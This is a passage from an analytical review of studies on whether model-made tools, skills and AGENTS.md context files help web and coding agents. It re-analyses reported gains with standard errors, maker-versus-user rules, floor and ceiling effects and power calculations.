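| GPT-5-nano | 23.9% → 31.0% (+7.1) | 11.2% → 13.2% (+2.0) | 8.9% → 14.4% (+5.5) |

Hybrid-Agent's human-made tools helped every model on both benchmarks. WALT's tools helped Grok, Mistral and GPT-5-nano on both, did little for GPT-5-mini and slightly hurt GPT-5. SkillWeaver's tools helped only GPT-5-nano on both.

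This pattern appears whether the change is measured in percentage points, relative terms or log-odds, because a fall in the success rate is a fall on all three scales.

With Hybrid-Agent's tools, however, weak models benefit most in relative terms but not in percentage points. On WebArena, GPT-5-nano more than doubled its success rate, while GPT-5 improved by only 37%. But GPT-5-mini gained the most points and GPT-5-nano the fewest.

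The averages in both tables weight each site equally, so a task on the small forum site counts for more than one on the shop. This matters for the smaller gains, such as GPT-5-nano's with SkillWeaver's tools on WebArena. It solved 98 tasks with the tools and 87 without them, a gain of 1.4 points when every task counts equally, compared with 2.1 when every site does. On the shop, it solved nine fewer tasks with the tools.

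### Which gains exceed chance

Lou and colleagues report one score for each condition and no confidence intervals. They set the temperature to zero to make the results reproducible, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that doing so doesn't remove run-to-run variation.

The paper doesn't list results by task, so calculating a paired standard error again requires assuming how often the two arms disagree. The 20% used earlier for WALT still looks reasonable. Hajimiri and colleagues' results for a plain agent on the shop imply that identical runs disagree on 8% to 12% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with the 15% from Ye and colleagues. Adding tools should increase the disagreement.

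For an average over $k$ sites with $n_j$ tasks each, and a share $D$ of disagreements, the standard error of a small gain is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{D}{n_j}}$$

This comes to about 1.7 points on WebArena and 1.6 on VisualWebArena. Averaging a model's gains over both benchmarks brings it down to 1.1.

| Model | WALT: average gain | In standard errors | SkillWeaver: average gain | In standard errors |
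|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Grok-4.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3.1 | +3.7 | +3.2 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | +5.7 | +5.0 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

There is good evidence that WALT's tools help GPT-5-nano and Mistral, but not that they harm GPT-5. On WebArena, GPT-5 solved 404 tasks with the tools, down from 416. It solved nine more on the shop administration pages and nine fewer on each of GitLab and the forum. The net change of 12 tasks is about one standard error.

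SkillWeaver's tools probably hurt GPT-5 and Grok, though this is less certain than it looks in the table. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten such gains would pass 1.96 standard errors even if tools had no effect. Tasks that share a template could also make the true standard errors around 1.5 times as large. GPT-5-nano's gain from SkillWeaver's tools is borderline. An agent that solves so few tasks probably has fewer tasks where the outcome differs with and without tools. If that share were 11% instead of 20%, the gain would be 2.4 standard errors.

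There's no such doubt about Hybrid-Agent's gains on WebArena. All five are more than five standard errors, even with the unpaired formula. On VisualWebArena, the gains for GPT-5 and Grok are only about two standard errors.

The most relevant comparison for the original dispute is between the gains of a weak and a strong model. With WALT's tools, GPT-5-nano's average gain was 7.1 points larger than GPT-5's, a difference of 4.4 standard errors. With SkillWeaver's tools, it was 4.7 points larger, or 2.9 standard errors. The WALT difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with a generous allowance for shared templates. In the original WALT study, the difference between models was only 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.

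### A rule about makers and users

Lou and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the model that uses the tools with the model that made them. In the notation used earlier, their rule is that model-made tools give consistent gains only when

$$p(\text{maker}, s, \text{no tools}) > p(\text{user}, s, \text{no tools})$$

by a clear margin, in the same scaffold $s$. They describe model-made tools as a one-way transfer of ability from stronger models to weaker ones.

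The model that made the tools in WALT was presumably GPT-5-mini, which scores 46.2% on WebArena without them. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5-nano score lower without tools, and all three improved with them. GPT-4o made the tools in SkillWeaver, and the researchers use the 22.6% score reported for it in the original paper. GPT-5-nano is the only model that scores clearly below that and the only one that improved on both benchmarks.

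The rule fits the results well, but few of them test it strictly. In SkillWeaver, GPT-5-nano is the only clearly weaker user. In WALT, Grok trails GPT-5-mini by only 1.7 points, and it leads by about 7 points in the other two frameworks. If a model's strength depends on the scaffold, the rule's prediction for that model does too. Grok's gains in WALT are also small enough to be due to chance, so the real evidence there comes from Mistral and GPT-5-nano.

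It is also uncertain whether GPT-5-mini made WALT's tools. If GPT-5 made them, the rule fails, because it predicts a clear gain for GPT-5-mini on both benchmarks, which did not occur.

### Changing the maker

The main experiment tests different models using the same tools. In a second experiment, Lou and colleagues kept the same user models but had different models build the tools, following each framework's own process. Building tools is expensive, so they did this for one site per framework: the shop administration pages for SkillWeaver and the forum for WALT.

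| Framework and site | Tool maker | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, shop administration | No tools | 43.4% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 28.6% | 12.1% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.5% | 31.3% | 17.6% |
| WALT, forum | No tools | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
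| | GPT-5 | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

GPT-5-nano is weaker than all three makers and gained in every case. GPT-5-mini gained on both sites only with tools from GPT-5. With its own tools, it solved eight more tasks on the shop administration pages but six fewer on the forum. GPT-5 hardly benefited from its own tools and did much worse on the forum with tools from the weaker makers.

The maker is stronger than the user in eight of the table's 18 cases across both sites. All eight show a gain of 4 to 14 tasks. Of the other ten cases, four show a gain and six show a loss.

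This agrees with the rule, but the evidence is weaker than 18 comparisons would suggest. With 182 tasks on one site and about 114 on the other, the standard error of each gain is five or six tasks. The three gains in a column are also measured against the same run without tools, so if GPT-5 got lucky in that run on the forum, all three libraries look worse for it than they are. The researchers also picked these two sites because they showed the most distinct trends in the main experiment, and when sites are chosen for an extreme result, some of that result tends to be luck.

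The results for GPT-4o's SkillWeaver tools and GPT-5-mini's WALT tools also match the main experiment to the decimal for all three users, so these results probably come from the libraries that the original teams released. If so, the comparison between makers partly compares the original teams' builds with new ones. The study also had only one library per maker and site, so it doesn't show how much two libraries by the same maker would differ.

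GPT-5's tools were the best of the three for every user on both sites. With GPT-5's tools instead of GPT-4o's, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano solved 3, 5 and 10 more tasks on the shop administration pages, and 12, 13 and 6 more on the forum. Better tools therefore helped strong users too, and weak users did not consistently gain more.

This suggests a simpler explanation than a transfer of ability. Stronger models write better tools, and a tool helps an agent if it does the job better than the agent would by clicking. The maker's strength would then matter only through its effect on tool quality. The two explanations make the same predictions as long as every model builds tools the same way. But if tool quality is what matters, a better building method should allow a weaker model's tools to help a stronger model.

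### What becomes of the two original claims

Prabhu and colleagues' claim that stronger models benefit more fails in their own framework with their own tools. The new study even includes the Classifieds site on which they based it:

| Model | Classifieds, without → with WALT's tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 32.5% → 39.3% | 6.8 |
| Mistral-Large-3.1 | 41.9% → 46.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok-4.1 | 50.0% → 51.7% | 1.7 |
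| GPT-5-mini | 56.4% → 59.0% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% → 63.7% | 3.4 |

Testing only the three strongest models would have shown gains of 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points, rising with the strength of the model. Prabhu and colleagues saw the same pattern, with gains of 1.5, 2.7 and 4.0. Adding two weaker models reverses the conclusion that stronger models gain more. The rise among the top three amounts to four tasks and may well be due to chance in both studies.

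The controlled study partly supports SkillWeaver's claim that weaker models benefit more from its tools. The weakest of the five models did gain the most. But Zheng and colleagues had found gains for both of their models, while the tools mostly had no effect on these five newer models or hurt their performance.

The rule doesn't explain the original results. In WALT's original test, GPT-4.1 scored far below GPT-5-mini without tools, so it should have gained the most, but it gained the least. The gains were small enough that chance could account for this. SkillWeaver's original result is less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4o gained 7.2 points on WebArena, about three standard errors, using tools that it had largely made itself. The rule predicts no reliable gain in that case.

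GPT-4o scored 29.8% with these tools in the original SkillWeaver study, while GPT-5-mini, which should be the stronger model, scored 27.3% with the same tools. This is harder to explain because Lou and colleagues report that they reproduced GPT-4o's SkillWeaver performance. GPT-4o may do unusually well with functions that record its own way of using a website. Running it with and without tools alongside the five models would have tested this.

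### Source and framework are still tied together

The study crosses models with frameworks, but in the main experiment each set of tools appears only in its own framework. The gains for WALT and SkillWeaver are therefore

$$\Delta(m, s_\text{WALT}, u_\text{WALT}) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(m, s_\text{SW}, u_\text{SW})$$

The scaffold $s$ and the tools $u$ change together, so either could cause the difference between the gains. The study lacks combinations such as SkillWeaver's tools in WALT's scaffold.

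The scaffold alone has a large effect on scores. GPT-5 without tools scores 52.9% in WALT, 39.2% in SkillWeaver and 36.5% in Hybrid-Agent. The extra tasks in WALT's runs can't explain the gap, because removing them would change GPT-5's score by at most about two points.

For each of the five models, WALT's scaffold without tools outscored Hybrid-Agent with its full library of human-made tools, by 1.8 to 7.3 points on WebArena. This complicates the finding that only human-made tools reliably help. Without tools, Hybrid-Agent is weak, perhaps because it reads two overlapping text versions of each page, cut off at a fixed length, and sees no screenshots. Its tools may have helped so much because they made up for bad browsing, and the same tools might add far less to an agent that browses well.

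Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WebXSkill*, came closest to separating tools from framework. Five members of that team also worked on the three-framework study. They moved SkillWeaver's and WALT's tools into one new framework and tested them on a cleaned set of 154 WebArena tasks:

| Tools | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 45.5% |
| SkillWeaver's | 59.7% | 43.5% |
| WALT's | 62.3% | 44.2% |

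No difference exceeds four tasks, and the standard error of a gain is about five or six tasks. The original scaffolds therefore don't seem to explain why GPT-5 didn't benefit from either library. This comparison included no weak models, so it doesn't show whether they would still benefit in a common framework.

Wang and colleagues also report that their framework raised success with SkillWeaver's tools by 22.3 points, from 37.4% to 59.7%, but part of that gain reflects a difference in tasks. The 59.7% comes from the 154 selected single-site tasks, while the 37.4% matches, site by site, Lou and colleagues' result for GPT-5 on the full set of single-site tasks.

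Using two benchmarks adds only limited variety, because they share two sites, a style of task and a scoring method. The study can't show whether its findings hold on live websites or in office software.

### Later and independent evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it, but other experiments bear on its rule.

One prediction is that models gain little from tools they make themselves. Hajimiri and colleagues tested Agent Skill Induction, in which the agent writes functions from its own successful runs as it works through the tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash and ten steps per task, the agent with these functions solved 41.0% of the tasks on four WebArena sites, averaged over three runs, while the plain agent solved 41.4%. The functions seemed to help by 4 points on the shop administration pages and to hurt by 4 on GitLab. This result supports the rule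 and comes from a different team, model and scaffold.

Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*, provide the test of a better building method. Their system looks for action patterns that recur across many successful runs, has GPT-4o turn each pattern into a function, and discards functions that fail on separate tasks. They built 20 tools from half of WebArena and tested six models on the other 406 tasks:

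| Model | Without → with tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 32.5% → 37.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5% → 33.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o (the maker) | 23.9% → 29.1% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% → 23.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.0% → 18.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% → 18.7% | 8.6 |

The weakest model gained the most, as the rule predicts. But GPT-5-chat gained 4.5 points even though it is clearly stronger than the maker, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing even though it is weaker. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so GPT-5-chat's gain is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The tools were also learned from half of the benchmark, which may have made them unusually well suited to the other half.

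In the same tests, results depended on how the tools were built, even when the models that made and used them stayed the same. GPT-4o gained 5.2 points on WebArena from SKILL-DISCO's tools but only 0.7 from tools it made with an offline version of Agent Skill Induction. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-4o solved 82.0% of the tasks without tools, 92.4% with SKILL-DISCO's tools and 47.0% with the 110 tools from the other method. Three quarters of the calls to those 110 tools ended in an error.

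How a framework offers tools can matter as much as the strength of the model that made them. Wang and colleagues also built a library of tools from recorded agent runs, which raised GPT-5's score from 59.7% to 69.5%, a gain of 15 tasks. When GPT-5 had to search the whole library instead of seeing only the tools that fitted the current page, it scored 59.1%. Without a check that removed broken tools, it scored 55.2%, below the agent with no tools. The tool-making model's strength can't explain these differences, because the same process produced the tools each time.

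Experiments with written skills raise doubts about both halves of the rule. *SkillGen* (2026) tested 120 pairings in which one model used another model's skill, and in 70% of them the model did at least as well as it did without the skill. It also reports that the strongest agents did not write the best skills. On ALFWorld, the most useful skills came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. *Skill Transfer* (2026), by contrast, describes skills that work for a strong agent but lose much of their value for a weak one. These skills leave out steps that the strong agent fills in by itself, so the weak agent needs a version that spells them out.

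## Results from one model family: skills and context files

SkillWeaver's claim that tools help weaker agents most came from a test of two OpenAI models, so it may not hold for other model families. Studies of written guidance better show how much the choice of model matters, because researchers have tried the same guidance on models from many developers. This guidance includes skills and *context files*, which are usually named AGENTS.md and hold standing instructions for any agent working on a particular code repository. Researchers disagree about whether either kind helps. The choice of model explains part of the disagreement, but less than some of them suggest.

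### Large gains on SkillsBench

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, paired each task with skills for the kind of procedure it requires. Agents attempt the task with and without the skills, and a test script decides whether they passed. The first version, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks with five runs per task in each arm:

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
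|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% (+23.3) | 21.6% (−0.4) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% (+13.9) | 32.0% (+1.4) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% (+14.5) | 15.2% (−2.1) |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% (+16.7) | 11.0% (0.0) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% (+14.1) | 25.0% (−5.6) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% (+17.4) | not tested |
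| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% (+13.6) | not tested |

The curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points on average. When the researchers instead told the agent to write down useful procedures itself before starting the task, the pass rate fell by 1.3 points on average. The models' procedures were often too vague, such as advice to use the data-analysis package pandas without explaining how. Lou and colleagues similarly found that models gain little from tools they make themselves.

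The families' average gains were similar, at 17.1 points for the Claude models, 15.5 for the Gemini models and 14.1 for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two successive versions of one model, differed by 9 points, more than any two families did, although with only 84 tasks some of that difference could be chance. Each model also ran only in its own developer's scaffold, so a family's gain includes the effect of the scaffold. Codex, for example, often acknowledged the skills but didn't use them. The Claude models may also have an advantage because their training covered Anthropic's skill format.

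Li, Chen and colleagues also report a *normalised gain*, the share of the remaining failures that the skills remove:

$$g = \frac{p_\text{skills} - p_\text{none}}{1 - p_\text{none}}$$

Unlike relative gain, normalised gain favours models with high starting scores. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the seven models, ranks first on relative gain, third on percentage points and joint fifth on normalised gain.

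The latest version has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, 15 of which use the open-source scaffold OpenHands. The average gain is almost unchanged at 16.6 points, but the gains for individual combinations span a wider range, from 4.1 to 25.7, so a team that tested only one combination could have found a small benefit or a very large one.

The result for self-written skills changed more. The agent now writes its skills in one session, and a fresh agent uses them in another. In the three combinations tested, scores fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that the procedure itself may explain part of the drop, since the second agent has to find the skills and, in Claude Code, may have access to files that the first one left behind.

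The 16.6-point gain is an average over tasks that suit skills. Reviewers ran agents with and without skills on the candidate tasks and rejected those that agents could solve without procedural guidance. They accepted 87 of 400 tasks. The skills came from the top quarter of a quality scale. Filtering tasks this way can greatly raise the average gain. If skills added 20 points on a quarter of all tasks and nothing on the rest, the average gain would be 5 points over all tasks, but 20 if the filter kept only that quarter.

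Even among the accepted tasks, the gains are uneven. Skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4% on one task and from 0% to 81.5% on another, and these two tasks account for 2 points of the 16.6-point average gain. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the average pass rate. For some of these tasks, the skill prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed, or software the agent couldn't debug.

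### Whether smaller models gain more

The dispute over which models benefit most has reappeared with skills. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills. They tested 19 combinations of model and scaffold on these tasks with and without the skills, for a total of about 38,000 runs. Smaller models gained more from the skills than larger ones did.

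Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, found the opposite for two models. GPT-5.5 gained more from skills than Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The study ran these two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 87 SkillsBench tasks in each of the Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw scaffolds.

The studies' scoring methods could explain both results. Shaposhnikov and colleagues had a language model award up to 100 points for completing the task and up to 100 for following the skill's instructions, then combined the two into one score. With partial credit, strong models that already score high have little room to improve. Cheng and colleagues used SkillsBench's pass-or-fail tests. Strict scoring like this can give strong models the larger gain in points, as with SkillForgeBench.

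The two studies also differ in what they score. In one task from Shaposhnikov and colleagues, the agent must repair a script that uses an outdated command-line program. The hidden scoring guide gives 10 points for checking the user's identity with the exact command `hf auth whoami`, which the skill specifies. An agent without the skill could solve the problem another way and lose those points. A gain on this part of the score shows that the agent followed the skill. That matters to a company with its own rules, but it doesn't show that the script works any better.

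Models differ a lot in how well they follow instructions. Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100 and the open model GLM 5.1 scored 85, while Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored about 57 to 60. A larger gain for smaller models therefore doesn't mean they catch up. Nobody has scored the same runs both ways, and the tasks and models also differ, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

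Cheng and colleagues also report that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others. In records of the runs, they saw weaker agents struggle with procedures that stronger ones could carry out or adapt, so some of these reversals are probably real.

But chance alone would produce many of them. In Zhang's coin-toss example with three runs per arm, a useless module seems to harm 34% of tasks, and by symmetry it seems to help another 34%. If skills were equally useless to all nine combinations on such a task, the chance that at least one would do better with them and at least one worse is

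$$1 - 2(0.656)^9 + (0.3125)^9 \approx 95\%$$

Many real tasks are so easy or so hard that an agent's result never changes, so the true figure under pure chance would be much lower than 95%. Even so, skills with no effect could produce mixed signs on 32 tasks. Distinguishing real reversals from chance would take many more runs per task.

A related finding from the same study is based on even fewer runs. For the 23 tasks with a single skill, the researchers ranked alternative skills from public marketplaces by how well they supported each task's operations. The pass rate was 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points higher with the top skill from this ranking than with the top skill from a ranking by relevance, depending on the combination. These figures imply three runs per task, so the improvement is three or four runs out of 69.

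### Separating a skill's content from its length

Adding a skill also makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt can distract a model whatever it contains. Comparing an agent with and without a skill therefore mixes the effect of the skill's content with the effect of its length. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) separates the two by using a control skill of nearly the same length that is unrelated to the project, such as one for a framework the project doesn't use.

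They took 31 public skills for web development and 50 programming projects, each a chain of 20 tasks. They judged which skills matched which projects and got 117 matching pairs. Four models then worked on every pair with no skill, with the matching skill and with the irrelevant one, three times each. An agent has two attempts at each task. The total effect of a skill splits into two parts:

$$p_\text{match} - p_\text{none} = \underbrace{(p_\text{irrelevant} - p_\text{none})}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(p_\text{match} - p_\text{irrelevant})}_{\text{content}}$$

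| Model | Total effect | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The matching skills lowered the average success rate of all four models, although the confidence interval for GPT-5.1 just includes zero. They also increased token use by 72% to 394%. A team that tested only Qwen would conclude that the skills contain useful advice but are too long, while one that tested only GPT-5.1 would conclude that the length is harmless and the advice is bad.

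Yang and Fan therefore call Sonnet and Qwen "length-distracted" and the other two "content-misled". The evidence for the length effect is good because the confidence intervals for Sonnet and Qwen exclude zero. The label "content-misled" is more doubtful, because GPT-5.1 lost 1.1 points from content while Sonnet lost 0.9, which Yang and Fan treat as compatible with zero. The "length" column may also include some harm from bad advice, since the instructions in an irrelevant skill can mislead an agent.

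Most of the reliable harm occurred on easy tasks, where success fell by 4.0 to 10.7 points. Yang and Fan suggest that a skill can commit an agent to details such as the text on a button, so if the agent gets them wrong on its first attempt, it repeats the mistake on its second. Without the skill, it might have tried something else.

They also tested five skill-project pairs in which the skill had helped on average, removing one part of the skill at a time. Code examples raised the success rate by an average of 4.2 points across the three models other than Sonnet, but including Sonnet changed the average effect to −0.7 points, which implies that the examples lowered Sonnet's success rate by about 15 points. With only five pairs, this difference could be due to chance, but the resulting advice to skill authors about including examples would have depended on whether a study tested only Sonnet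 or only the other three models.

Yang and Fan found almost no correlation between a skill's effect on one model and its effect on another. They compared every two models across the 117 pairs, and all six correlations lay between −0.08 and +0.12. In one pair, Sonnet gained 33 points while DeepSeek and Qwen each lost 22. They conclude that nobody should choose skills for one model based on tests with another.

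That advice is sensible, but the correlations don't prove that skill effects are specific to a model. Noise in the measurements also pushes correlations towards zero. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliability coefficients of the effects measured on two models, meaning the shares of their variation that reflect real differences between pairs, then

$$r_\text{observed} = r_\text{true}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

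If each model's measured skill effects had a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 between two models would show up as 0.1. Low reliability is plausible here because the tasks in a project build on each other, so one early failure can make an agent fail many later tasks. Correlating a model's skill effects in some of its runs with its effects in other runs would test this. If that correlation is low, a low correlation between models is little evidence that skills affect them differently.

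### What the skill studies disagree about

Yang and Fan present their losses as part of a conflict with SkillsBench's large gains. They also cite SWE-Skills-Bench, where 39 of 49 skills did nothing for the pass rate on software tasks. The studies differ in almost everything:

| Study | Tasks | Scoring | Agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues, latest version | 87 tasks in eight fields, selected to need skills | Pass or fail | 18 combinations, mostly in OpenHands | Gains of 4.1 to 25.7 points |
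| Shaposhnikov and colleagues | About 1,000, generated from the skills | Points from a language model | 19 combinations | Smaller models gain more |
| Cheng and colleagues | The 87 SkillsBench tasks | Pass or fail | Three models in each of three scaffolds | GPT-5.5 gains more than Qwen3.5-27B |
| Yang and Fan | 1,000 web development tasks | Pass or fail, two attempts | Four models in one scaffold | Losses of 1.3 to 4.2 points |

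SkillsBench found gains and the web development study found losses, and the choice of tasks is a better explanation than the choice of models. Model choice can't explain the difference because both studies tested models from several families, and within each study every average had the same sign. SkillsBench's reviewers kept tasks that are hard without a skill, while Yang and Fan took an existing benchmark and matched skills to it by framework. A model that has seen a great deal of React code in training probably doesn't need a document about React. The first version of SkillsBench also supports this explanation, with a gain of 51.9 points on healthcare tasks but only 4.5 on software engineering. Both results can be right, because specialised instructions can help a lot with unfamiliar procedures and interfere with familiar ones.

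### Two studies of context files

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a context file, which typically describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Most coding agents load this file automatically.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, took 124 changes of at most 100 lines each that developers had made to ten repositories. They restored each repository to its state before the change and had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, make the change with and without the repository's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 17%.

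Although the design is paired, those percentages compare the medians of the two arms, so they don't measure the typical saving on a task. The averages fell by about 20% on both measures. Average total tokens fell by 10% and median total tokens rose by 1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the changes were correct. They inspected 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, which rules out empty answers but not incorrect ones. An agent that skips its tests also finishes sooner, so a shorter run is an advantage only if the work is as good.

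*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) did measure correctness. The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They used 300 tasks from a standard benchmark of well-known repositories and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files.

Developer-written context files raised the success rate by about 4 points on average. Agent-generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the standard benchmark and by 2 on the new one. None of these effects was statistically significant. Each agent ran only once per task, so if outcomes with and without a file differ on 20% of the 138 tasks, the standard error of one agent's gain is 3.8 points. For the average over four agents, it is between 1.9 and 3.8 points, depending on how similarly the agents respond to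 the files. A true gain of several points from developer-written files is therefore quite possible.

The increase in cost is much clearer. With generated files, the average cost per task rose by 20% on the standard benchmark and 23% on the new one. With developer-written files, it rose for all four agents:

| Agent | Cost per task, without → with developer's file | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 → $1.30 | +13% |
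| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 → $0.54 | +42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 → $0.19 | +6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 → $0.15 | +15% |

The extra cost came largely from the agents following instructions in the context files. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the tools the context files mentioned. They called uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

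Gloaguen and colleagues also gave two weaker models, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, context files generated by stronger models. Success was 2% higher on one benchmark and 3% lower on the other than when the weaker models used files they had generated themselves. So the strong-to-weak pattern that Lou and colleagues found for web tools did not appear in this test.

### How later papers describe the conflict

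Only one of the two studies measured success, so they don't contradict each other about it. Later papers still describe them in different ways. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports that Lulla and colleagues found lower token consumption, though this is clear only for output tokens, and that Gloaguen and colleagues found marginal gains from human-written files.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, attributes the conflict partly to model families, saying that one study used Codex and the other used Claude. This is a mistake, since only one of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested was a Claude agent. In the abstract of their first version, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that context files tend to reduce success, but in the later version they conclude that the files have no significant effect.

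The real conflict is about cost, and the model family can't be the cause, because both teams ran Codex with closely related models and developer-written context files. Lulla and colleagues found that Codex produced 20% fewer output tokens on average when given the files, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that it cost 42% more and used 20% more reasoning tokens.

Lulla and colleagues suspect that context files save time by telling the agent where things are. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on their own tasks and found that context files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps before an agent first opened a file that needed changing. The two studies' results may instead differ because of the tasks or the context files. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes, and only repositories whose context files described the project, its structure and its conventions.

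### A test with two agents

Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on real changes from three Python repositories. Both agents attempted 15 tasks, and Codex attempted two more. They worked without any context, with the full context file in the prompt, or with a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. Three runs per task in each arm gave 288 runs:

| Context | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
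|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 runs (53.3%) | 30 of 51 runs (58.8%) |
| Full file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Context had no measurable effect on correctness for either agent. Khatri then examined runs that had failed only a few of the hidden tests. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Such mistakes come from a lack of programming skill, and a page of project conventions would not have prevented them.

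### Floor and ceiling effects

Most of the tasks in this experiment could not have shown an effect, because moderately useful guidance does not change the outcome on tasks that an agent never solves (the *floor*) or always solves (the *ceiling*). Suppose that a context file raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 on every task. An agent's chance of success would rise from 50% to 62% on one task, but only from 2% to 3.3% on a second and from 98% to 98.8% on a third. Three runs per arm have almost no chance of revealing the effect on the last two tasks.

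If a share $f$ of the tasks is informative, meaning that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and guidance adds $\delta$ points on those tasks, the measured gain is roughly

$$\Delta = f\,\delta$$

The share $f$ depends on both the agent and the task set. A team might screen tasks with agent A and keep those A sometimes solves, so that 80% are informative for A. A stronger agent B might always solve most of these tasks, leaving only 30% informative for B. If the context file adds 10 points on informative tasks for both agents, A gains 8 points overall and B gains 3. The team would probably conclude that context files help A but not B, when the gains differ only because B had fewer tasks on which the file could matter. B's small gain is accurate for these tasks but is weak evidence of how much the file would help B on harder ones.

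To get more informative tasks, Khatri screened 84 candidates with Codex and added four that it sometimes solved, but these would not necessarily be informative for Claude. The two agents' pass rates on the 15 tasks that both attempted had a rank correlation of 0.75, yet six of those tasks were informative for only one agent. Claude passed one task in four of nine runs, while Codex never passed it. On another, Claude passed all nine runs and Codex passed six.

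Some of this mismatch may be chance. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will pass all nine runs with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. Two agents with that success rate would fall into different categories on 47% of such tasks. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates in small samples, gives p-values of 0.08 and 0.21 for the two examples above. Agents surely differ in which tasks they find hard, but nine runs are too few to sort individual tasks reliably.

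### How many tasks a test of context files needs

The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Khatri estimated it by simulation. With 17 tasks and three runs per task, the experiment would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

A standard formula shows where such numbers come from. If $V$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two arms, the number of tasks required for 80% power is about

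$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true average effect, 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 10-point effect, 120 to 200 tasks correspond to a $V$ between 0.15 and 0.26. Because $\delta$ is squared, smaller effects take far more tasks to detect. With the same variance, detecting the 4-point gain that Gloaguen and colleagues saw from developer-written files would take 750 to 1,250 tasks with a single agent.

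In Khatri's own simulation, going from three to ten runs per task raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which contradicts his claim that more runs barely help. For a claim about coding in general, adding tasks is still more useful than adding runs, as the standard errors for WALT showed earlier.

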